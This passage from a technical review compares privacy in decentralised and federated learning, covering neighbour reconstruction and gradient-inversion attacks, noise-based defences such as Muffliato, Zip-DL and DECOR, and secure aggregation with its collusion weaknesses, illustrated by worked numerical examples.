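Reconstruction is easiest when clients only gossip, without any training. Suppose three clients on the line A–B–C hold the private numbers 6, 3 and 0 and repeatedly average with their neighbours. A first receives B's 3, and one round later it receives B's new value, which is also 3. A knows that B averaged three numbers with equal weights, so it can solve 3 = (6 + 3 + *c*)/3 to recover C's number, *c* = 0, without ever exchanging a message with C.

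On a larger graph, every message gives the attacker one such equation. If $a_j$ is client *j*'s private number, the message that neighbour *v* sends after *t* rounds of averaging is

$$\sum_j (W^t)_{vj}\,a_j$$

where $W^t$ is the weight matrix multiplied by itself *t* times. The attacker collects these equations and solves for as many of the unknowns as it can. It may not get all of them. If two clients are linked only to B, with equal weights, their numbers always reach A as a sum, and A can't separate them. Which clients are exposed depends only on the graph and the weights, so anyone who knows these can check for exposure before a single message is sent. El Mrini and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting it from the graph's shape. In their small examples, adding one client to a graph sometimes exposed everyone and sometimes protected clients who had been exposed.

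They ran this version on random graphs and on Facebook friendship networks. A single attacker could typically recover the values of many clients well beyond its neighbours. Attackers with more links recovered more values, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on both kinds of graph. In the Facebook networks, attackers mostly reconstructed the values of clients in their own cluster of friends.

Real training is harder, because every client adds a new gradient each round and the unknowns multiply faster than the equations. El Mrini and colleagues get round this by assuming that each client's gradient stays roughly constant over the rounds under attack. Let $g_H$ be the constant training steps of all the clients other than the attackers, and $W_{HH}$ the weights those clients give one another. Measured from a common starting model, the updates they send in round *t* are then approximately

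$$x_H^{t+1/2}\approx\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{t}W_{HH}^{\,i}\Big)g_H+\text{the effect of the attackers' own messages}$$

The attacker knows what it sent, so it subtracts the effect of its own messages. It then estimates $g_H$ by least squares from the updates it receives, and runs an ordinary inversion attack on each recovered gradient.

In the hardest test, 31 clients stood in a line with the attacker at one end. The attacker obtained informative images from clients up to 28 links away with logistic regression on CIFAR-10, and up to 26 links away with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Another test arranged clients in a network based on marriages between 15 Florentine families of the fifteenth century. Most clients, except those at the edge, could reconstruct a large share of the others' images. In that test, a reconstruction counted as successful if its peak signal-to-noise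 ratio was above 10, a lenient threshold that allows a typical pixel error of almost a third of the brightness range. Many of the images shown are much better.

These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker has to know the whole graph and its weights, which is plausible for hospitals whose partnerships are public. Each client held a single data point. The attack began when the models were near convergence, with learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001, so the gradients barely changed. Pasquini and colleagues' clients used learning rates that started at 0.1 and finished at 0.0001. El Mrini and colleagues' reconstructions failed at higher learning rates.

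Reconstruction over long distances also depends on exact arithmetic. If the clients on the line average with equal weights, a contribution from 28 links away first reaches the attacker at less than a trillionth of its original strength. Rounding the parameters or adding a little noise would probably hide it. Clients two or three links from the attacker don't have this protection, and in a sparse graph a client has often never heard of the people at that distance, even though its neighbours trust them.

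### Does removing the server help?

Pasquini and colleagues concluded from their attacks that no communication graph lets decentralised learning protect clients from a curious participant as well as federated learning does. Adding links makes each update less revealing but makes gradients easier to recover. In decentralised learning, any client with enough links can become a powerful attacker, whereas in federated learning only the server can.

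Ji and colleagues, who compared neighbours with a curious server, also ran gradient inversion on ten clients training ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Averaged over all clients, an attacker with four neighbours produced worse reconstructions than a server, but their quality approached the server's as links were added. However, their setup overstates what a neighbour gets on a sparse graph, because clients send each other gradients directly and a neighbour never has to recover one by subtraction.

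Their calculation also underestimates leakage, because it ignores the information that gossip carries beyond direct neighbours. El Mrini and colleagues' reconstructions show that this can be a lot. The result that neighbours learn no more than a server still holds, since everything a neighbour receives is computed from gradients that the server would also receive, but leakage isn't simply proportional to the number of links.

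### Distributed optimisation instead of averaging

A stronger case for removing the server comes from changing the algorithm. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, studied two methods, ADMM and PDMM, in which clients never average their models. Each client instead minimises its own loss under the constraint that linked clients must end up with the same model. Every link carries auxiliary variables *z* that push the models at its two ends together. Client *i* computes its next model as

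$$x_i=\arg\min_x\Big(F_i(x)+\sum_{j}B_{ij}\,z_{ij}^{\top}x+\tfrac{\rho d_i}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here the sum runs over its $d_i$ neighbours, $B_{ij}$ is +1 at one end of a link and −1 at the other, and $\rho$ is a constant. At the minimum the slope is zero, which means

$$\nabla F_i(x_i)=-\sum_j B_{ij}\,z_{ij}-\rho d_i x_i$$

An attacker that knows the client's model and all of its *z* values can compute the gradient. To prevent this, each client chooses random starting values for *z* and sends them once to its neighbours over encrypted channels. After that, the clients send only the changes in *z*, unencrypted. Part of the initial randomness stays in *z* permanently, but it does not affect the models the clients converge to. The attacker knows the starting values on its own links but not those on links between two honest clients, so the unknown values leave a fixed mask on the gradient.

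Suppose an honest client's gradient is −7 in one round and −5 in the next, and its mask is 100 in both. The attacker sees 93 and then 95, so it can tell that the gradient rose by 2, but not that it was −7. The masks at the two ends of a link cancel, so if the client's only honest partner has a gradient of 4 in the first round, the partner's mask is −100 and the attacker sees −96. The attacker adds this to 93 and gets −3, the sum of the two gradients.

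In general, the attacker learns how each client's gradient changes from round to round. It also learns the sum of the gradients in each group of honest clients that stays connected when the attackers are removed from the graph. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) had already found that leakage depends on the size of these groups, and that an attacker who knows the graph would corrupt the best-placed clients first to split the groups up.

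Yu and colleagues prove that an attacker never learns more this way than it would from seeing every client's gradient, as it would in a federated system with a curious server or readable traffic. The mask can be small. On MNIST, starting values with a variance of only 0.00001 made the masked gradients less useful to an attacker than the changes and the sums, without reducing accuracy. Federated learning can't use this masking because it needs at least as many links as participants, and a server with *n* clients has only *n* links among *n* + 1 participants.

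The advantage disappears if all of a client's neighbours are attackers, because its group then consists of itself alone and the sum is its own gradient. It also disappears for logistic regression. When a client holds one example, the change in the weights' gradient is the change in *p* multiplied by *u*, and the change in the bias's gradient is the change in *p*, so dividing the first by the second gives *u* again.

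For neural networks, Yu and colleagues could only measure the gap by running attacks. In a network of 50 clients, they inverted gradient changes for batches of one to eight images and reconstructed worse images than from full gradients at every batch size. Gradient changes shrink towards zero as training converges, so late rounds revealed little. The changes also hide the signs from which an attacker normally reads the labels, so the attacker had to try every label in turn. The gap persisted with larger networks, other datasets, other inversion methods and membership inference. All of these attacks are older than Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's. The theorem guarantees that the gap can't reverse, but its size against the best current attacks is unknown.

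### Which claims conflict

| | Pasquini and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Averaging models | Averaging gradients | Distributed optimisation with secret starting values |
| Decentralised attacker | One client that may choose its links | One client, averaged over all positions in a fixed graph | Colluding clients that also read all unencrypted traffic |
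| Federated attacker | A client, and separately the server | The server | Anyone who sees every client's gradient |
| Verdict on removing the server | No benefit | Less leakage on average | Never more leakage, and less for neural networks |

Pasquini and colleagues' claim about communication graphs assumes an honest server, so neither of the other analyses contradicts it. Even with distributed optimisation, the attacker learns the sum of the honest clients' gradients, which a federated client can also work out from the global average, but it also learns how each client's gradient changes. Clients that have a trustworthy server are better off keeping it.

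The papers conflict over whether a decentralised attacker can match a curious server. Pasquini and colleagues say that it can if it connects to every client, and their subtraction attack shows this for D-PSGD. Ji and colleagues' average assumes a fixed, sparse graph, so it applies only where someone can stop an attacker from adding links. With distributed optimisation, even an attacker connected to every client can't remove the mask, because it doesn't know the starting values that two honest clients sent each other. Pasquini and colleagues' broader conclusion, that decentralisation offers no security advantage over federated learning, is therefore too general. They tested only averaging, and Yu and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are hard to compare directly because the methods and attackers differ.

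The question is still unsettled. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that recovers individual updates despite secure aggregation, cites both sides without choosing between them. The less favourable answer applies to most existing systems, though. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that most decentralised methods are peer-to-peer versions of federated averaging and that few researchers have explored distributed optimisation. A client in one of these peer-to-peer systems sends its neighbours unmasked models, so it has to rely on added protection to keep its data from them.

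## How well does adding noise protect the models, and what does it cost?

Noise can hide a client's data from its neighbours, but only if it is about as large as the most that data could contribute to the model. That much noise seriously damages training if it stays in the model, so researchers have looked for noise that hides each message but mostly cancels when clients average their models.

### Clipping the gradient and adding noise

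Before its training step, a client limits how far its data can move its model. If the gradient *g* is longer than a threshold *C*, the client shrinks it to length *C*. It then adds random Gaussian noise *z* to every parameter:

$$\tilde g=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big)\,g+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The client trains with this noisy gradient and sends the resulting model. Clipped gradients are never longer than *C*, so replacing the client's whole dataset changes the clipped gradient by at most 2*C*. The noise has to hide a change of that size.

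In the toy example, A's first gradient was −12. With a threshold of 5, A clips it to −5, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, the largest possible change in the clipped gradient. If the noise is 8, the gradient becomes 3 and A sends −1.5 instead of 6. When B reverses the training step, it gets 3, which A could easily have produced from very different data. For this single message, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.4 at $\delta$ = 0.00001.

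The client sends a new message about the same data every round, and the leaks add up. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 4.4 over 100 rounds takes ten times as much noise in each round as a single round would need. Protecting single records instead of a client's whole dataset takes less noise, because one record is only part of a batch and many batches don't include it.

Noise harms large models more than small ones. Clipping caps the length of the whole gradient, but the noise is added to every parameter, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a classifier with 124,000 parameters and $\sigma=2C$, the noise is about 700 times as long as the clipped gradient. Only averaging over many clients and rounds can reduce the noise enough for the model to learn.

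### The price of having no server

Suppose 100 clients each hold a number that their data can shift by at most 10, as in the toy example. A trusted server could average the numbers before adding noise. One client can then shift the average by at most 0.1, so noise of 0.1 gives the same $\varepsilon$ of 4.4.

Without a server, neighbours read each message before any averaging, so each client has to add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its own number. The average of 100 independent noises has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1, ten times that with a trusted server. With *n* clients, the typical error is √*n* times as large as with a trusted server, and the squared error is *n* times as large.

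*Local differential privacy* holds even if an attacker reads every message, while *central differential privacy* covers only the average or the final model. *Distributed differential privacy* is a compromise between the two. Each of the 100 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is too little to protect its own number, but the combined noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10. This is safe only if nobody sees the individual messages, so it has to run inside a cryptographic protocol such as secure aggregation.

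| Who adds the noise | Noise on each message | Noise in the resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted server, after averaging 100 clients | 0 | 0.1 |
| Each of 100 clients, with only the sum visible | 1 | 0.1 |
| Each of 100 clients, with every message visible | 10 | 1 |
| Each client on a ring, averaging once with two neighbours | 10 | 5.8 |

The last row shows the normal situation in decentralised learning. A client on a sparse graph averages only a few noisy models at a time, so it trains on a much noisier model than a federated client would. Noise this large also makes it harder to tell an honest model from a poisoned one.

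### Muffliato and privacy per pair of clients

Local differential privacy overstates what a curious client can learn in a closed network, because the client reads only the messages it receives. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) introduced *pairwise network differential privacy*, which measures the privacy loss separately for each pair of clients. For a client *u* and a curious client *v*, it limits how much the distribution of everything *v* receives can change when *u*'s dataset changes. It measures this change with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which can be converted into $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

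In their algorithm, also called Muffliato, each client adds noise once after its training step. The clients then average with their neighbours several times before training again. After *t* averaging rounds, a message from *v*'s neighbour *w* contains a mixture of many clients' numbers and all of their noise. Compared with reading *u*'s noisy number directly, the share of the privacy loss that this message causes is

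$$\frac{(W^t)_{wu}^2}{\sum_j (W^t)_{wj}^2}$$

The numerator is the squared weight of *u*'s number in the message, and the denominator is the sum of the squared weights of everyone's noise. Cyffers and colleagues add up these fractions over all the messages that *v* receives.

In a large ring with weights of 1/3, if *u* is a direct neighbour of *v*, *u*'s first message has a share of 1, so **_v_ learns as much from that message as it would under local differential privacy**. If *u* is two links away, its number first reaches *v* mixed with two others, and the share is (1/9)/(3/9) = 1/3. At three links, the share is 1/19, or about 5%.

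The mean privacy loss towards *v* across all *n* clients is the local loss multiplied by the number of messages *v* receives, divided by *n*. With 1,000 clients, ten neighbours each and ten averaging rounds, *v* receives 100 messages, so the mean loss is 10% of the local loss. Cyffers and colleagues point out that this mean is not itself a privacy guarantee. The ten neighbours of *v* still incur the full local loss.

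Distance also protects less than the shares suggest, because messages that contain the same noise can reveal more together than separately. The reconstruction by El Mrini and colleagues also works on noisy numbers, so on the line A–B–C, A can recover C's noisy number from B's first two messages. C therefore has only its local protection against A, although the formula gives a loss of one third for these two messages. The mean still holds, because 100 messages give *v* at most 100 equations about 1,000 noisy numbers.

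The gain in accuracy depends on the graph. For the same mean privacy loss, the error on an expander graph matches a trusted server's up to constant and logarithmic factors, while on a ring it is no better than under local differential privacy. Cyffers and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on housing data with 2,000 and 4,000 clients, drawing a new random graph after each gradient step. The model was about as accurate as one trained by a server averaging equally noisy updates, and changing the graph spread the privacy loss more evenly over the clients.

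### Muffliato at three noise levels

Neural networks tolerated the noise much less well than logistic regression. In the paper that introduces the noiseless method Shatter, Biswas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with data that differed between clients. They compared Muffliato, with ten averaging rounds per training round, against ordinary decentralised learning on a graph that changed every round. They searched for one noise level at which membership inference worked nearly as well as without noise, one at which it mostly failed, and one in between.

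| Noise ($\sigma$) | Model accuracy | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | better than without noise | only marginally less successful |
| 0.05 | training broke down after about 45 rounds | no usable model to protect |
| 0.1 | the model never learned | less successful, but against a useless model |

The accuracy gain at the lowest noise level came from the ten averaging rounds, which also meant sending ten times as many models. No level gave both a useful model and a clear reduction in the attack's success. The test covers only one network and one dataset, so its results may not apply to every setting, and the researchers were promoting an alternative. It also compares noise levels, not values of $\varepsilon$. Even so, it shows how narrow the usable range can be, and Biswas and colleagues stress that nobody can predict the right noise level before training.

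### Zip-DL: noise that cancels among one client's messages

If a client sends the same noisy model to every neighbour, the noise stays in the network until averaging reduces it. Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2024) proposed Zip-DL in *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*. In Zip-DL, a client adds different noise to the copy it sends each neighbour and chooses the noises so that they add up to zero. The client doesn't have to coordinate with its neighbours and needs only one averaging round per training round.

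With equal weights, the client draws one random number per recipient, including itself, and subtracts the mean of these numbers from each. Suppose B, whose update is 3, draws 7 for A, −2 for C and 1 for itself. The mean is 2, so the noise values are 5, −4 and −1. B adds these to its update, so it sends 8 to A and −1 to C, and uses 2 in its own average. Each client's next model is noisy, but B's noise cancels out in the average of all the models.

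Zip-DL is weaker against neighbours who collude. If A and C pool what they received, they compute (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5, close to B's true 3. Only the noise on B's own copy still hides the true value. In general, if all of a client's *m* neighbours average their copies, they reduce the noise to 1/*m* of its size on a single message, whereas independent noise would fall only to 1/√*m*. The researchers extend their pairwise guarantee to colluding clients, but the privacy loss grows as more of them pool messages. The clients' average model also contains none of the added noise, so Zip-DL does little to protect that average if the clients publish it.

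The formal guarantee for training has two other weaknesses. The proof assumes that adding Gaussian noise to a model simply adds Gaussian noise to its gradient, which is not generally true of neural networks. The numerator of the bound also more than doubles every round, so the bound can't give a useful $\varepsilon$ over hundreds of rounds. The guarantee for averaging without training has neither problem.

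The evidence for Zip-DL therefore comes mainly from testing it against attacks. In these experiments, 128 clients with six neighbours each trained a classifier of about 90,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. Each client held around 390 photographs, mostly from two classes. With noise a quarter the size of a typical gradient, Zip-DL reached 72% accuracy, four percentage points less than training without noise. The noise reduced the success rate of a linkability attack, which guesses whose data produced a given model, by 52 points. At matched noise variance, Muffliato did not reach 50% accuracy once the noise exceeded a sixteenth the size of a typical gradient.

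These accuracies are given for a noise level, without a corresponding $\varepsilon$. The attacks also examined one model at a time. The researchers acknowledge that Zip-DL does best against attacks that don't combine information across rounds, but a patient neighbour could combine it.

### DECOR: noise that cancels between neighbours

*The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes DECOR, an algorithm in which noise cancels between pairs of clients. Every two neighbours agree once on a secret random seed over an encrypted channel. In each round, both use the seed to generate the same large random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts, as in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a small amount of independent noise, which does not cancel and so protects the average.

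For simplicity, this example ignores the small noise and adds the large noise directly to the updates. The clients' updates are again 6, 3 and 0. A and B share a noise value of 40, and B and C share 25. A sends 6 + 40 = 46, B sends 3 − 40 + 25 = −12, and C sends 0 − 25 = −25. B averages all three messages and gets the correct result, 3. A and C are not linked, so each misses one message and the noise does not fully cancel. Their averages are 26.7 and −20.7 instead of 5 and 1. The mean of the three models is still 3, and further averaging brings the models back together. Allouah and colleagues prove that this leftover noise slows training but fades faster than the other sources of error.

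Their guarantee, *secret-based local differential privacy*, holds against an attacker that reads every message but doesn't know the seeds. Against an outside eavesdropper, the Rényi privacy loss in one round is at most proportional to

$$2C^2\left(\frac{1}{n\,\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2}+\frac{1-1/n}{\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2+a\,\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{ind}}$ is the size of the independent noise, $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ is the size of the shared noise, and *a* is the graph's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how hard it is to split the graph. If the shared noise is large enough, the second term almost vanishes, leaving the first, which is what a trusted server would achieve. With 100 clients, an independent noise of 1 then gives as much protection as a noise of 10.

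A poorly connected graph needs more shared noise. For 16 clients, the algebraic connectivity *a* is 16 on a complete graph and about 0.15 on a ring, so the ring needs shared noise with roughly 100 times the variance. More of that noise also remains after each averaging step on a ring.

DECOR is unsafe on the line A–B–C because B is A's only neighbour. B knows the noise of 40 that they share and can subtract it, leaving A with only the small independent noise. A graph protects clients from *q* colluding clients only if it stays connected after the removal of any *q* clients, so a ring can withstand one curious client but not two. In the example with 100 clients, if all of a client's neighbours collude, the effective noise protecting that client falls from 10 to 1, and its $\varepsilon$ for a single round rises from 4.4 to about 90.

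The experiments trained 16 clients on a ring, a torus and a complete graph. On MNIST, with a small neural network, record-level privacy and $\delta$ = 0.00001, central differential privacy was almost ten percentage points more accurate than local differential privacy at the smallest $\varepsilon$ tested. DECOR on a ring or torus came within one point of the central result. On two simpler tasks, DECOR's loss was about a tenth of the local method's. These tests used easy tasks and calibrated the noise to protect against an outside eavesdropper, the weakest attacker considered. They support the claim that cancelling noise recovers most of the lost accuracy, but they don't show that it would do so for a large model with colluding neighbours.

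Later designs choose the correlations between clients' noise more carefully. In *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025), the CorN-DSGD algorithm bases them on the averaging weights.

### Better accounting for the same noise

Some of the apparent cost of noise came from loose calculations. Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, replaced separate proofs for each algorithm with one calculation. They write everything an attacker observes over the whole training run as

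$$\mathcal O = A\,G + B\,Z$$

where *G* stacks all the clients' gradients and *Z* all their random noise. The matrices *A* and *B* depend on the graph, the algorithm and what the attacker can see. Changing them is enough to switch from an eavesdropper on every link to one curious client, or to a client that knows some of DECOR's seeds.

The calculation then considers all the messages together. In gossip, the same noise returns in message after message, so a later message often reveals little that the earlier ones didn't. The original analysis of Muffliato still counted a separate privacy loss for each message. Joint accounting always lowered the estimated loss on the graphs that Bellet and colleagues tested. On the line A–B–C, however, it raises the estimate, because it correctly gives no privacy benefit for the distance between A and C.

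A newer analysis recalculated the privacy loss for decentralised training with one averaging round per gradient step. The graphs included 100 randomly linked clients, a Facebook friendship network of 148 people, and 271 servers of the video platform PeerTube. For clients up to two links apart, the original analysis gave no improvement over local differential privacy, while the new one reduced the calculated loss by up to a factor of ten. For clients three or more links apart, the reduction was at least a factor of 100. The algorithm and its noise stayed the same, so clients can either claim a stronger guarantee with the same noise or keep the same guarantee with less noise.

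Other nodes' noise can also help protect a sender's gradient from a direct neighbour, though not in the first round, when only the sender's own noise hides it. In later rounds the sender's model also contains noise from its other neighbours. An attacker linked to all of them can subtract that noise, as in the gradient recovery attack, which removes the extra protection.

### The best results so far

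For clients that trust nobody, the strongest recent result comes from the same paper. Its method, MAFALDA-SGD, correlates each client's noise over time. Noise from every round accumulates in the model, so a client can later subtract some of the noise it added earlier and leave less in the final model, as long as each message still contains enough fresh noise. How much to subtract depends on the graph and on how often each record is used, and anyone who knows both can calculate it before training. Clients share no secrets, so the guarantee holds even if all the others collude.

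Bellet and colleagues tested MAFALDA-SGD on the Facebook network, with a small neural network that predicts house prices. For the same $\varepsilon$, its test loss was 31% lower on average over the last 50 steps than that of existing private methods. It needed half as much $\varepsilon$ as they did to reach a test loss of 0.75. The correlations in the noise have to suit the graph. A simpler method from centralised training, which subtracts all of the previous round's noise, failed to learn at one of the privacy levels where MAFALDA-SGD succeeded. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, MAFALDA-SGD was more accurate than the private alternatives at every $\varepsilon$ tested. Its relative gains were largest where privacy was strictest.

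Another way to reduce the accuracy lost to noise is to train several models instead of a single shared one. In Maheri, Siby and colleagues' *P4* (2024), clients with similar models form small groups. Each client keeps a private model, which learns from a noisy *proxy model*, and shares only the proxy with its group. In tests on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a single linear layer on handcrafted image features, P4 was 6% to 40% more accurate than earlier private peer-to-peer methods for $\varepsilon$ between 3 and 20.

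The shallow model is part of the reason, since it has far fewer parameters to add noise to. The upper end of the privacy range also gives very weak protection. At $\varepsilon$ = 3, an output can be about 20 times as likely with a record in the training data as without it, and at $\varepsilon$ = 20 about 485 million times. DECOR comes closer to the accuracy of a trusted server than either method has been shown to, but only for clients whose neighbours don't all collude.

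## Does secure aggregation among neighbours hide each client's model?

Secure aggregation hides a client's model from a curious neighbour acting alone, provided that the neighbour also receives models from at least one other client. It protects much less against neighbours who pool their results, because on a sparse graph each of them holds a different average of overlapping models. Its masks cancel completely, so it causes almost no loss of accuracy.

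### Masks that cancel in the sum

According to the survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022), the usual technique, pairwise masking, comes from SecAgg, a federated learning protocol. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 6, 3 and 0 and want a collector to learn only the total. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

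| Client | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | + 50 + 20 | 76 |
| B | 3 | − 50 + 30 | −17 |
| C | 0 | − 20 − 30 | −50 |

The messages add up to 9, so the average is 3, exactly as without masks.

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 1,000, the messages are 76, 983 and 950, which add up to 2,009 and wrap round to 9. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so the chance that A sends 76 is the same whatever its update is. DECOR's shared Gaussian noise also cancels in the sum, but it only partly hides each update. As in DECOR, each pair of clients can generate all its masks from one shared seed.

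If B colludes with the collector, they can remove the 50 that A shares with B from A's message, but not the 20 that A shares with C. If C also colludes, they can see A's update. A client's update therefore stays hidden within one aggregation as long as at least one of its masking partners is honest.

### One aggregation per neighbourhood

In federated learning, the server receives every masked message, so the masks cancel when it adds the messages together. In a sparse graph, the mask shared by clients A and B cancels only at a client that receives messages from both.

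CESAR, the protocol proposed in *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024), uses a separate set of masks for each recipient. Before a client sends its model to a recipient, R, it agrees on masks with R's other neighbours, who may not be its own neighbours. R then averages the masked models it receives together with its own model. A client with six neighbours prepares six differently masked copies of its model and may have to coordinate with up to 30 other clients.

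On the line A–B–C, A and C jointly mask the updates they send to B, so B learns only that they add up to 6 and can no longer spot a poisoned model among them. B is A's only neighbour, so B has nobody to mask with when it sends to A. Whatever cryptography they use, A can subtract its own share from its new model and find B's update. CESAR drops any parameter that carries no mask, so A would receive nothing from B and never learn from the others.

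When every client has several neighbours, secure aggregation blocks attacks that need individual models, including functional marginalisation and recovering gradients by subtraction. Biswas and colleagues measured its effect on membership inference, using 32 clients with five neighbours each and CIFAR-10 data that differed between clients. They attacked a victim's model alone, then its average with one other neighbour's model, then with two, up to the average of all five neighbours' models. The attack's AUC was 0.24 lower for the average of all five than for the victim's model alone, and it dropped sharply after adding just one other model.

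Preparing a different copy for each neighbour is wasteful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* that on some graphs one masked message can serve all neighbours. A trusted party first gives every client a secret key, chosen so that each client can cancel its neighbours' combined keys by adding a known multiple of its own key.

Suppose six clients are arranged as a prism, which is two triangles with matching corners linked, and use arithmetic modulo 5. Clients 1 to 6 have the keys 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 and 4, and each adds its key to its update before sending it. Client 1 adds up the masked updates from clients 2, 3 and 4, whose keys total 8. It then adds twice its own key, which brings the total of the keys to 10, or 0 modulo 5, and leaves only the sum of the three updates.

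For rings, prisms and complete graphs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the trusted party needs only as many independent random numbers per parameter as a client has neighbours, however large the network. Using so few is unsafe if clients collude. In the prism, three random numbers determine all six keys, so clients 1, 2 and 3 can pool their keys and work out everyone else's. The proof covers only a curious client acting alone, and each key can be used only once.

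Other designs remove one weakness but not both. Clients can agree on keys in pairs instead of relying on the trusted party, but *Optimal Communication Rate of Secure Aggregation over Ring Networks with Pairwise Keys* (2026) shows that this can require longer messages on a sparse graph. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) gives a scheme that withstands collusion, but only on complete graphs.

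### The cost of dense graphs

Masking can add little communication. In *Decentralized Learning Made Easy with DecentralizePy* (2023), 48 clients trained for 10,000 rounds, and secure aggregation increased the data they sent by about 3%.

The overhead rises when clients save bandwidth by sending only part of their models, a technique called *sparsification*. Clients that choose different parameters can mask only the ones they have in common. If R's three neighbours choose parameters {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, then parameters 3 and 4 have no masks and CESAR drops them. Clients must therefore select more parameters than they intend to send. To send 30% of the model, a client must select 34% when every client has six neighbours, and 44% when every client has three.

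Clients also have to tell their masking partners which parameters they chose. If they choose at random, they only need to share a seed, and CESAR's total overhead stayed between 7% and 11% in tests with three and six neighbours. If they choose the largest parameters, they must send every partner a list of their choices. Biswas and colleagues measured the overhead of this coordination in a network of 96 clients, each selecting 40% of its parameters.

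| Neighbours per client | Average number of masking partners | Data each client sent to coordinate masks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.63 GB |
| 6 | 26.9 | 2.77 GB |
| 9 | 53.5 | 5.49 GB |
| 12 | 75.2 | 7.77 GB |

Each partner adds about 0.1 GB. The number of partners grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours until it approaches the size of the network.

On dense graphs, the models themselves make up most of the traffic. In a round with 100 clients, a ring needs 200 model transmissions, a graph with six neighbours each needs 600, and a complete graph needs 9,900, while federated learning needs 200. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation on a complete graph can match the privacy of federated learning against passive attackers, but every client then has to communicate as much as a federated server would. Decentralised learning then loses the communication savings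 that motivated it.

### Subtracting one average from another

On a sparse graph, two colluding clients can expose a victim by comparing averages. Suppose P has the honest neighbours V, X, Y and Z, while Q has only X, Y and Z. The updates of V, X, Y and Z are 6, 2, 9 and 4, P's own is 4 and Q's own is 5. All weights are equal. Both colluders end up with an average of 5, and neither average reveals V's update. Together they proceed as follows:

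1. P averaged five models, so their total is 25. Without its own 4, the total is 21.
2. Q averaged four models, so their total is 20. Without its own 5, the total is 15.
3. The two totals differ only by V's update, which is 21 − 15 = 6.

Stronger cryptography doesn't prevent the attack, because the colluders use only the results the protocol is meant to give them. Pasquini and colleagues note that the attack works even if trusted hardware computes the averages. One person who controls two clients and chooses their links can set up the attack.

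CESAR's protection against collusion doesn't cover this case. Its clients can require every parameter to carry at least *s* masks, and Biswas and colleagues present a theorem that *s* colluding clients then cannot learn any honest client's parameters. In the example, every message to P carries three masks and every message to Q carries two, so all of them meet a requirement of two, but two colluders still recover V's update. The requirement prevents colluders from removing the masks within one aggregation, but not from comparing two aggregations.

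In their simulation of 100 clients with 25 neighbours each, 15 colluders and a requirement of nine masks, the chance that any honest client was exposed was 1.45%. This figure also counts only exposure through stripped masks and omits exposure through neighbourhoods that differ by a single client. Colluders placed at random in such a dense graph would rarely have such neighbourhoods, so the omission matters mainly when attackers choose their links.

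In a complete graph, everyone receives the same total, so there are no such differences to exploit. But Q can pretend that V has dropped out. Protocols built for unreliable networks then let Q compute the total without V, and subtracting this from P's total gives V's model. Q has to lie to do this, so it is no longer merely curious. Clients can prevent the attack by refusing to complete an aggregation with anyone missing, but they then lose a round whenever a client really crashes. CESAR can instead discard only the parameters that the missing client had selected. With 20% of clients crashing every round, its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.4% to 71.5%.

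A single average is enough to expose an update if all but one of a corrupted client's neighbours are colluding. The corrupted client can subtract their updates and its own from its new model, leaving only the honest neighbour's update. On a ring, any two adjacent colluders expose the honest clients on either side of them. If a random 10% of the clients on a large ring collude, about 2% of honest clients are exposed in this way. On a random graph where each client has four neighbours, about 0.04% are.

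### Repeated sums

Colluders can also solve for several clients at once. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) gives an example with three colluders who each see the sum of two clients' models. The models of clients 1 and 2 add up to 7, those of clients 1 and 3 to 13, and those of clients 2 and 3 to 8. The three sums total 28 and count every client twice, so the three models total 14. Subtracting each sum from 14 gives the model of the client left out of that sum: 7 for client 3, 1 for client 2 and 6 for client 1.

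The colluders can collect these sums at different times. In the setting that Dekker and colleagues study, clients wake at random times and change their models only then, so sums taken at different times can contain the same unchanged model. Each update adds only one new unknown.

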